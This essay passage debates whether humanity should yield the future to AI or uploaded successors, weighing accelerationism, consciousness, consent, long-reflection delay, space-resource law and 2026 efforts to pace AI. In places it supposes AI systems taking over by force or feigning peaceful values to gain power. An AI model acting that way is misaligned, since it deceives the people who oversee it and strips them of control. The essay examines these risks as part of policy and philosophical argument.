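Today's AI fits this description badly. Developers train large networks and then struggle to find out how they work, so they can copy these systems without understanding them, which is how Sutton describes living things. Coming later also doesn't make a stage better. In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) calls AI the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and says that people should therefore embrace it with courage and pride. But the death of the Sun is also inevitable, so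 inevitability alone is no reason for pride.

Sutton called the outcome an "unalloyed good" in Singapore, according to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*, but he told Patel that some forms of succession could be bad. He also told Patel that people could choose to regard AI systems as their offspring or to be horrified by them. Patel replied that kinship would not settle the matter, because the Nazis were human and nobody would be comfortable handing power to a future generation of Nazis.

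### From energy to value

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, a pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos introduced it in May 2022. Two months later, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out its basis in physics in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They want civilisation to extract free energy (energy that can do work) "at grander and grander scales". That is close to making a higher K value a goal in itself, although they do not name the Kardashev scale.

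Their argument can be put in three premises:

1. Physics favours arrangements of matter that capture more free energy and turn it into entropy, a measure of disorder.
2. Life, intelligence and markets are increasingly effective arrangements of this kind.
3. People ought to help along what physics favours.

It follows that people should speed up the growth of civilisation, whatever its minds are made of. Jezos and bayeslord say that e/acc has "no particular allegiance" to biology.

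The first premise overstates the science. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* traces it to the physicist Jeremy England, whose work builds on a result by Gavin Crooks. Crooks compared the probability of a microscopic change with the probability of its exact reversal:

P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^(Q/kT)

Here Q is the heat that the change releases, T is the temperature of the surroundings, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. If Q is ten times kT, the change is about 22,000 times more likely than its reversal. Changes that release a lot of heat are therefore very hard to undo, but the formula does not imply that they are more likely than changes that release less. A sheet of paper would release plenty of heat by burning, yet it can lie in a drawer for centuries. England's theory also accounts for how easily matter can get from one arrangement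 to another.

Even if the first two premises were true, the third would need its own argument, and Jezos and bayeslord offer only the phrase "will of the universe" for it. A reader commenting on the *Notes* imagines a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because her body's nutrients will be useful to younger living things. The doctor may be right about the nutrients, but the patient still has good reason to want treatment.

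Someone who valued only entropy production would have no reason to prefer a civilisation's swarm of solar collectors to a cloud of black dust. If both absorbed all the Sun's light and were at the same temperature, they would produce the same amount of entropy.

The defenders' best answer is to stop appealing to the will of the universe and treat energy as a means. Thought and experience are worth having, they need energy, and most of the available energy lies beyond the Earth. A civilisation that stays on one planet will also eventually meet a disaster it cannot survive. Jezos and bayeslord come close to this argument when they say that expansion is necessary to maintain life and intelligence.

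This is a reasonable case for leaving the Earth. But it justifies growth only when the energy is used for something worthwhile, which a K value does not measure. It also supports expansion under human direction as much as expansion by independent machines. Jezos and bayeslord add that minds must become non-biological to reach the stars, and the weight of a crewed starship makes this claim somewhat more plausible. But people can send machines to the stars and still choose the machines' goals.

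E/acc would leave that choice to competition. Jezos and bayeslord argue that no regulator can predict a society well enough to steer it, and that markets adapt better because they try many things at once. Markets often do adapt better when it comes to products. Buyers would still make their own choices, but nobody would choose the overall result, which could be one that almost all of them would have voted against.

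### Copying human minds

Some people who dislike being replaced by machines would accept becoming machines. Moravec describes a robot surgeon that scans a patient's brain layer by layer while the patient is awake. The surgeon writes a program that imitates each layer, checks that its signals match those of the living tissue, connects it to the rest of the brain and removes the original. By the end, the skull is empty and the patient's mind runs on a computer, where it can think 10,000 times faster.

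In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) works out what would happen if such copies, which he calls ems, were cheap. Employers could copy a good worker a million times, so wages would fall to little more than the cost of running an em. Most ems would be copies that ended after a short task. The economy would double every few weeks. At one doubling a month, nine doublings would take nine months. Energy use might grow more slowly, because Hanson expects ems to run on very efficient hardware.

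Biological humans would live comfortably on the margins of this society. A summary of one of Hanson's talks, also called *The Age of Em*, describes them as retired and living off fast-growing investments. They would have little chance to take part in politics. A typical working em would run at about 1,000 times human speed. Hanson thinks giving each em one vote would work badly, because ems can copy themselves, and suggests weighting votes by speed. If the same rule applied to humans, ten million of these ems would have as much voting power as ten billion people.

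Humans would still be deciding in one sense, since every em would remember having been human. But Hanson expects most wages to go to copies of about 1,000 people, or one in eight million of those alive today, and employers would have selected them for productivity. Everyone else would be about as subordinated as if the new rulers were AI.

Hanson also assumes that an em is conscious. An Econlib reviewer complained in 2016 that he "only pretends to dodge philosophy of mind". In a later Econlib discussion, a commenter asks why replacing brain cells with chips should be more horrifying than replacing an arm, provided that the chips do everything the cells did, including producing experiences. Few people would object if the chips did all that, but nobody knows whether they would.

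### Merging with machines

Sutton's conclusion allows for augmented humans as well as AI, and many people find the prospect of augmented humans more attractive. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), doubts that humans will merge with machines by default. He notes that people have not merged with swords, cars or laptops, even where surgery could have made it possible. A calculator inside the head is hardly more useful than one in the hand, and a deeper merger would mean rewiring so much of the brain that the result might no longer be the same person.

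Pacemakers and hearing implants show that people will accept machinery in their bodies when it restores something they have lost. Alexander's stronger argument is that if other kinds of work follow the same course as chess, merged humans would be useful for a short time and then fall behind AI with no human part. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, a human and a chess program together could beat a program alone, but now the human adds nothing.

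A merger could keep humans in charge only if the human part continued to make the decisions. If that part was slower, merged minds that relied on it would be at a disadvantage against those that didn't. Moravec's uploaded patient illustrates a less obvious problem. He alters his own mind to reduce boredom, then needs more memory, and soon his friends complain that he has become more like the machines than the person they knew. Although he agrees to every change, he may end up with little in common with the human he was at the start.

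### A successor on conditions

Alexander would accept the right kind of successor to humanity. He would want it to be conscious, to consist of distinct individuals, and to care about things like art, philosophy and science for their own sake. Above all, he would want it not to take over by force. He contrasts a future in which AI systems remember humans fondly and build a strange but rich culture across the galaxy with one in which a single unconscious system turns everything into paperclips. He expects the default outcome to fall somewhere between the two.

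Under this position, humans would still decide whether to give up control, by setting conditions and judging whether a system met them. Judging this would be hard, because nobody has a reliable test for consciousness, and a system that wanted power would have good reason to pretend to be peaceful and to enjoy music. Alexander points out that making a successor worth trusting would take much the same work as making AI that people could trust with the decision. A society that had done this work would be under less pressure to hand over control.

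Patel suggests a looser condition, based on how parents treat their children. Good parents do not plan their children's careers, but they try to teach them to be honest and to refuse to do harm. Sutton asked whether everyone shared any values. Patel did not think so, but said parents can still give their children a good education. The comparison is helpful, except that parents start with a child whose nature is much like their own and who for years is too weak to overpower them.

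### A galaxy with nobody in it

The most serious objection to a handover is that the successors might have no experiences. They could build Dyson swarms around every star, prove theorems and trade with one another without experiencing any of it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom compared such a world to "a Disneyland without children". If only experience gives things value, replacing humanity with a Type III civilisation of this kind would be no better than leaving the galaxy empty.

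Jezos and bayeslord reply that people need not worry about "zombie" intelligence, because conscious minds will outcompete unconscious ones. They give no evidence that consciousness is an advantage in itself. Chess programs beat every human player, and hardly anyone thinks they are conscious. Consciousness might be how evolution made animals intelligent, but it may not be the only way to produce intelligence.

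Moravec asks how anyone could prove that a robot was not conscious if it acted conscious and said it was. But the lack of such a proof is a poor reason to stake the future on robots being conscious, especially when designers can train a machine to say that it is.

He has a better argument, which he first proposed at school, based on gradually replacing a brain. Suppose a surgeon replaces one neuron with a chip that sends the same signals. The patient behaves as before, and it is hard to believe that losing a single neuron ended their experience. The same seems true of each further replacement, so a brain made entirely of chips should be conscious too. Critics can answer that experience might fade along the way. The patient would not report this, because the chips would produce the same speech whether or not experience had faded.

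Even if the argument succeeds, it applies to machines that reproduce the workings of a human brain. It is much less reassuring about AI built on other principles, which is the kind that companies are building and that Sutton expects to take over. On this question, uploaded humans would therefore be safer successors than designed AIs.

### Is it favouritism to prefer humans?

At Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015, the Google co-founder Larry Page accused him of being a "specieist" for preferring humans to digital life. The term implies that caring more about one's own species is a prejudice like racism. Jezos and bayeslord similarly expect people to come to see a human-centred view of intelligence the way they now see the belief that the Sun goes round the Earth.

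Hanson argues for the charge in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023). Natural selection favours creatures that favour their descendants, even strange ones. Human behaviour now depends more on culture than on DNA, so he counts culture as part of our "genes". Developers are giving AI human traits such as laughter, friendship and a respect for law, and AI will pass these on. Hanson concludes that AI systems are our descendants and that treating them as hostile aliens is an evolutionary mistake.

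A commenter on Overcoming Bias' *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* objects that biologists would not use the word this way, and that Hanson has not explained why anyone should care about having descendants of this kind. The second objection is the important one, because natural selection also selects against contraception, and people who use it are not making a mistake. Like the accelerationist argument from physics, Hanson's argument from evolution does not explain why we should want what the process favours.

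He also compares fearing AI to refusing to let anyone leave Earth in case people in space become more powerful. He means this to sound absurd, but people on Earth would have good reason to worry about whoever, human or not, controlled a swarm of collectors that could overheat the planet.

*Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* reconstructs Hanson's complaint and shows where the disagreement lies. People fear AI more than future humans because they think it is more likely to kill, to overthrow governments and to pursue goals that leave the future worthless. The extra fear is mere partiality if these beliefs are false, but if they are true, a person with no special attachment to humans would share it. The dispute is therefore mostly about how AI will behave, and calling someone a speciesist does not help to settle that question.

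Alexander tests the charge by imagining a fleet of advanced, conscious aliens on its way to kill everyone and take the Earth. He expects that even Page would want to stop them. He adds that it was not racist of Native Americans to resist colonists who wanted to wipe them out. People have rights to their lives, liberty and property, he argues, that do not depend on being the most intelligent species. This reply works against violent replacement, but it is weaker if humans have fewer children and leave the future to machines that treat them well.

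### Who has agreed to this?

When Platt asked about people who do not want this kind of progress, Moravec answered that "they'll get used to it". He compared progress to natural evolution, which happens to people whether or not they want it. He also said that the market would let everyone choose whether to buy a cleaning robot, then one that learns, then one that seems to care about them.

Someone who buys a robot to clean the house agrees only to having the house cleaned. They could gladly make every such purchase and still vote against machines taking over the Earth, and a person who bought nothing would live with the same result. Moravec's replies also conflict, since a process that happens to everyone regardless of what they choose cannot be voluntary.

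Sutton agrees that change should be voluntary, which he called "a very important point". But his first premise was that no organisation can speak for humanity, which would mean nobody could consent on its behalf. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports a speech in which he recommended "decentralized cooperation", where people or machines with different goals work together for mutual benefit. That protects consent between the parties to a bargain but does little for everyone else it affects.

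He also observes, correctly, that most people already have little influence over governments or nuclear weapons. But people have removed governments before, which they could not do with a successor species.

A deliberate handover to machines would be closer to one group deciding that its own children should inherit everyone else's country than to one generation succeeding another. Defenders can point out that no generation agrees to be replaced by the next, but children usually take over as their parents age and die, without needing to displace them.

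Support for succession is hard to judge from general surveys about AI. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. These are forecasts, so a researcher who supports succession could give the same answer as one who opposes it.

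### What waiting would cost

A handover would be permanent unless the successors chose to reverse it. The Econlib commenter who compared brain chips with artificial arms also doubts that humans could go extinct once ems exist, because a society able to copy brains could easily grow new people from stored genetic information. Moravec expects superintelligent machines to recreate past humans in simulations. Both may be possible, but the machines would decide whether humans returned and on what terms.

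Declining to hand the future to machines is easier to reverse than handing it over. People who say no this century can say yes in the next, when they may know whether machines have experiences. They would lose very little by waiting. On Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, a thousand-year delay for research into consciousness would put fewer than 1,000 of 762 million galaxies out of reach.

Moravec answers that waiting is dangerous too, since an asteroid, a disease or a change in the Sun could end humanity first. Natural disasters on that scale are too rare to justify hurrying by a few centuries, and people could guard against many of them with obedient machines and settlements of their own. Competition is a stronger reason to hurry, because if one company or country released independent machines that could copy themselves, everyone else would gain nothing by waiting.

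## Agreeing who decides before expansion begins

Competition makes waiting difficult, even for people who see no reason to hurry. Some philosophers therefore want humanity to agree on who will make its decisions, and to secure that agreement, before anyone expands into space. Toby Ord set out the best-known version of this idea in *The Precipice* (2020). In a passage quoted in *What is existential security*, he says humanity should first reach a place "where existential risk is low and stays low". Humanity would then enter a period he calls the long reflection, and try to achieve its potential only afterwards.

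An existential risk is a risk of extinction, or of another disaster that permanently ruins humanity's prospects. During the long reflection, people would work out what kind of future is best and avoid anything they could not undo, such as filling the galaxy with self-copying machines. Ord thinks this could take centuries, and he puts security first because even small risks add up over that time. A risk of 0.1% a year gives a 63% chance of catastrophe within a thousand years.

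### Why the first claims might last

An online essay, *The Most Important Thing We'll Ever Do*, argues that nobody should trust whoever reaches space first to build a utopia. People have made serious moral mistakes throughout history, and the essay claims that one mistake on an important question could lose nearly all of the future's value. If a good future depended on ten independent moral questions, and the first settlers had an 80% chance of getting each one right, they would have an 11% chance of getting all ten right. If reflection raised the chance on each question to 95%, the overall chance would be 60%.

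The essay probably exaggerates the harm one mistake would do, since settlers who could still change their minds might correct it. It also suggests having superintelligent AI philosophers do much of the thinking. They might find better answers, but unless people could reject those answers, the AIs would be choosing humanity's course.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) give reasons to think the first settlers' mistakes could be permanent. They expect AI to fit a century of technological progress into a few years, during which governments would face one hard-to-reverse decision after another. One danger they list is a race to grab resources beyond Earth, whose winner could use them to outgrow everyone else.

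Claims to other stars could last even longer if a settled star is easier to defend than to attack. If a settler arrived ten years before a rival and its industry doubled every year, that industry would be about 1,000 times larger when the rival landed. But an attacker could strike without landing. One of Armstrong and Sandberg's 15-tonne probes would hit with the energy of about 200,000 one-megaton bombs if it never braked. The impact would destroy a factory but only a tiny part of a swarm with quadrillions of separate collectors, so the defender may well have the advantage.

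### What each second of delay costs

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many lives humanity forgoes by not yet having expanded into the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He assumed that the supercluster contains 10¹³ stars. A computer powered by one star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and he estimated that a human brain performs 10¹⁷. He also made a more cautious estimate that included only biological humans.

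| | Simulated minds | Biological humans |
|---|---|---|
| People each star could support at once | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁰ |
| People the supercluster could support at once | 10³⁸ | 10²³ |
| Lives forgone per century of delay | 10³⁸ | 10²³ |
| Lives forgone per second of delay | about 10²⁹ | over 10¹³ |

Bostrom concluded from these figures that reducing existential risk matters more than expanding quickly, because galaxies last for billions of years. If a settled supercluster could support people for one billion years, a delay of 10 million years would lose 1% of those lives. An extra one-in-a-hundred chance of never expanding would lose as many on average. He therefore reckoned that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. He used his title, *Astronomical Waste*, for the loss from expanding late, but many writers now use it for the loss from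 failing to expand, according to an encyclopedia entry of the same name.

Ord reached a similar result by considering the expansion of the universe, which carries about one part in five billion of the reachable universe out of range each year. A simple calculation supports his figure. A spacecraft that left today at almost the speed of light could eventually reach galaxies now up to about 16.5 billion light-years away. Each year of delay shortens that radius by one light-year. Volume is proportional to the cube of the radius, so the yearly loss is 3 parts in 16.5 billion, or one in 5.5 billion.

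By either method, a thousand years of reflection would lose us no more than a millionth of the future. The dangers during that time matter much more. Ord puts the risk of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids and volcanoes at about one in 10,000 per century, or one in 1,000 over a thousand years, which is a thousand times the loss from the delay itself. He thinks the risks people create are far larger. The losses from a long reflection would therefore be small only if humanity had made itself safe first.

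### Whose lives count

Bostrom's calculation assumes that creating a happy person is good in itself, that the value of lives adds up without limit, and that a life matters equally whenever it is lived. Bostrom shows that these moral assumptions can be relaxed somewhat. His readers need not be utilitarians, for example, and could also value friendship or art, as long as an important part of what they value keeps adding up.

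Many people reject the first assumption. The philosopher Jan Narveson argued in the 1970s that we should make people happy, but that creating more happy people is morally neutral. On this kind of view, called person-affecting, the 10²⁹ people who never come into existence lose nothing. Economists often reject the third assumption and give less weight to later benefits. The next table shows how much difference this makes.

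| What matters | Delay worth accepting to cut existential risk by one percentage point |
|---|---|
| All possible lives, whenever they occur | over 10 million years |
| All possible lives, discounted by 1% a year | 1 year |
| People alive today, if advanced technology would let survivors live for a very long time | 16 months |

The last row uses the present death rate. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%, so each year of delay would deprive that share of people of a very long life. Bostrom accepts that someone with a person-affecting view should care about speed as well as safety. If people alive today had no hope of living long enough to benefit, such a person would have much less reason to hurry, but would also see extinction as one great disaster among others, such as poverty and disease.

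Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has a personal reason to care about speed, because his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later. Yet The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him saying that "even an extra year or two" before AI becomes critically capable could greatly reduce the risk. By the calculation in the last row, a two-year delay would be worth it if it cut the risk by at least 1.5 percentage points. That is about a third of the risk for anyone who thinks AI has a 5% chance of destroying humanity. A short delay is therefore fairly easy to defend on any of these views, but defending a delay of centuries depends on caring about people who do not exist yet.

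### A company that mines the Moon

The main law on who may take what in space is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which the United States, Russia and China have joined. Article II forbids countries to appropriate the Moon or any other part of space by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or by any other means. Article VI makes each country responsible for what its companies do in space and requires it to authorise and continually supervise them.

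The treaty does not settle whether a company may own what it extracts. A 2015 American law allows citizens to own, use and sell material they take from the Moon or an asteroid, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. Defenders of these laws compare extraction to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch even though nobody owns the water. More than 50 countries have joined the Artemis Accords, a set of principles that the United States and seven partners first signed in 2020. The signatories agree that extraction is not in itself appropriation, but the accords are not legally binding, and Russia and China have not joined.

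The fishing comparison works poorly for a company that takes everything. One asteroid three kilometres across contains enough material for a Type I civilisation's collectors, and a company could turn all of it into collectors without claiming to own the asteroid.

Suppose an American firm builds solar collectors from lunar soil. It digs ten metres deep across a square ten kilometres on each side, less than a three-hundred-thousandth of the Moon's surface, and extracts about 1.7 billion tonnes. If half of that becomes collectors as heavy and efficient as those in the Mercury plan, they will supply about 10¹⁴ watts in space near the Earth, five times what humanity uses now.

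| Question about the firm | Answer under the present rules |
|---|---|
| Does it own the site? | No |
| Does it own the soil it extracts and the collectors it makes? | Yes, under American law |
| How many collectors may it make? | The treaty sets no limit |
| May it keep others away from the site? | The Artemis Accords provide for "safety zones", but only as a temporary means of avoiding interference |
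| Who shares in the energy? | Article I calls for space activities to benefit all countries, but gives none of them a share |
| May it put weapons in orbit? | The treaty bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction there |
| Who can make it stop? | The US government |

Denying the firm ownership of the land offers little protection, because the firm needs so little of it. The firm could also argue that a beam carrying power to the Earth is not a weapon, although the same equipment could heat a city. If only one government supervises the firm, other countries can influence it only through diplomacy, and even that government would find it hard to enforce its rules against machines on the Moon that no longer needed supplies. The FCC's licence for SpaceX shows how narrow such supervision can be today. A country that dislikes the treaty can leave on one year's notice, and if its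 companies' industry is doubling every year, it would double once in that time.

### Sharing the Sun

The 1979 Moon Agreement went further, calling for an international system to manage lunar resources and share the benefits fairly. But fewer than 20 countries belong to it, and none of them is a leading space power. *How to make the future better* suggests restrictions that might attract more support. Governments could ban companies from owning or using certain types or amounts of space resources, or require approval from several countries before anyone claims them. The restrictions could be temporary, or begin only when an intelligence explosion has started or the space economy has reached 1% of the size of the Earth's.

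A delayed start would make agreement easier, because no existing company would have much to lose. The 1% trigger would still leave little time, because a space economy that doubled every year would overtake the Earth's within seven years. Negotiators spent nine years on the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which then took another 12 to come into force. Countries would therefore have to write the rules, and agree on how to enforce them, before the trigger.

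Divided equally among 8 billion people, the Sun's output would give each person more than four times the power of a whole Type I civilisation. Two countries with equal chances of winning a race might therefore prefer a guaranteed half to an even chance of everything or nothing, since half would cover any human need and losing could mean subordination. This argument is weaker for someone who counts every additional life equally, as Bostrom's calculation does, because twice the energy would be worth twice as much to them. But they would still benefit from a bargain, because it would avoid the losses and danger of fighting.

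### Slowing AI itself

Expansion on this scale depends on AI, so slowing AI would also give people more time to agree on rules for space. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The letter asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The signatories believed that companies were close to fully automating this research and that doing so would be dangerous.

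The letter asks only for the option of slowing down, and it is not binding. IFP wants the United States to use its talks with China to prepare ways to verify an agreement. President Trump seems unlikely to accept limits. At a summit in China on 19 November, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, as reported in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

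In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on safety could keep up. He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators permanent access, similar to an employee's, so that they can check its training and safety practices.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
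3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with other countries, including China.

Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation and listed steps that Anthropic was taking voluntarily. These are still promises and proposals, and neither company would break the law by abandoning them.

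The political scientist Dave Karpf doubts that AI companies should set the pace at all. He points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Limits agreed among the leading companies could protect them from newer rivals, which is a good reason for elected governments to write the limits. But a company can have a financial interest in slowing down and still be right about the danger.

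The US government has so far preferred self-regulation. On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting companies police themselves. Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor and put a committee of independent directors in charge. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* notes that the accord is not legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding".

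The accord names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can choose its own. The text quoted in Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* leaves open turning these steps into law "over time". CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials and companies set some dates on 3 December. The companies are to hire auditors by the end of the year and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and they aim to hold their first board reviews by that date too. SpaceX attended the meeting, but the accord covers AI models, not satellites, energy or claims to space.

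In September, the United States and China also agreed to hold what Washington calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, expected the two sides to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release. The two countries also agreed to set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents.

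After Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced that both had agreed never to launch a major military operation without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This comes closest to a rule about who decides. If both countries kept to it, AI could not legitimately start a war alone. But Bessent described no treaty or means of checking compliance, and the wording would allow a single official to approve whatever the AI advised. The leaders were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

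By early December 2026, then, none of the four efforts had produced a legally binding limit on how fast AI advances.

### Rivals who do not wait

A country that leads in AI can safely slow down only while its lead lasts. Amodei therefore wants the United States to keep advanced chips from China and guard its models against theft, so that China does not overtake it during a slowdown. Those measures could lengthen the lead, but they also make China less likely to cooperate. The blogger Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump answered the call to slow down with "whoever wins AI wins", while Beijing dismissed the call as a "Cold War playbook".

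A pause in space expansion would be easier to check than a pause in AI, because nobody can hide a heavy rocket launch. Inspectors would still need to start early. A secret lunar factory that doubled its output every year could at most double between annual inspections, but one that doubled every month could grow about 4,000-fold. Few countries and companies can reach the Moon today, so governments could police expansion much more easily now than after many groups have self-copying machines.

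Some rivals would accept a pause because they expect to lose the race. The leader has less reason to agree, unless it fears losing control of its own AI systems or expects the others to sabotage it. The best time to agree is therefore before anyone knows who will win.

### Police with too much power

An authority that could stop every unauthorised launch might itself become dangerous, because whoever controlled its surveillance and weapons could dominate everyone else. Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion-braked probes for journeys within the galaxy would weigh only 100 grams at launch, so a complete ban would eventually require watching every large laser and power supply in the solar system. In *AI 2027*, the committee that keeps AI under human control ends up holding almost all the power.

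Countries can also police one another without a central authority. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and each let the other's inspectors watch. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of breaking it. A three-decade pause on AI would be useful, but a long reflection might need centuries.

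Several countries could also run the checks jointly and require more than one of them to consent to each launch. That would make it harder for a single government to use the system for its own ends. The members could still all join together against everyone else, which is one reason to limit the authority's power to launches and leave other matters, such as taxes and speech, to existing governments.

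### A pause that never ends

Even a well-run pause could become permanent. Its officials would gain power from it, and people born during it might see expansion as reckless. Hanson has argued that a world government strong enough to hold everyone back might never let anyone leave, since distant settlers would escape its control. By Bostrom's reckoning, a 1% chance of never expanding would be as bad as a 10-million-year delay, so it would be ten thousand times as bad as the delay from a thousand-year reflection.

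People might also reflect for centuries without agreeing. Moral questions may have no answer that everyone would accept, and a vote among people who had all learned from the same AI advisers would be poor evidence that they had found one. Dividing the resources would then be more realistic than waiting for agreement on how to use them. Groups could each try their own ideals, but they would still need common rules against attacking one another or creating minds only to make them suffer.

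One safeguard is to specify in the agreement how the pause will end. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes a scheme for AI companies in which a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities triggers a pause. Other developers also stop related work, and all of them resume once they have met agreed safety conditions. Governments could do something similar for space by making a ban expire every 20 years unless most countries renewed it. An expiry date would protect against endless delay, but it would also give a rival a date to prepare for, so countries would have to agree before then on how to divide new resources.

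Governments could also restrict only the steps that are hard to reverse. They could allow scientific missions, a few lunar mines and even solar collectors with a short working life, while holding back self-copying factories and probes to other stars. Humanity could then use far more energy than it does today without first deciding how to use the rest of the galaxy.
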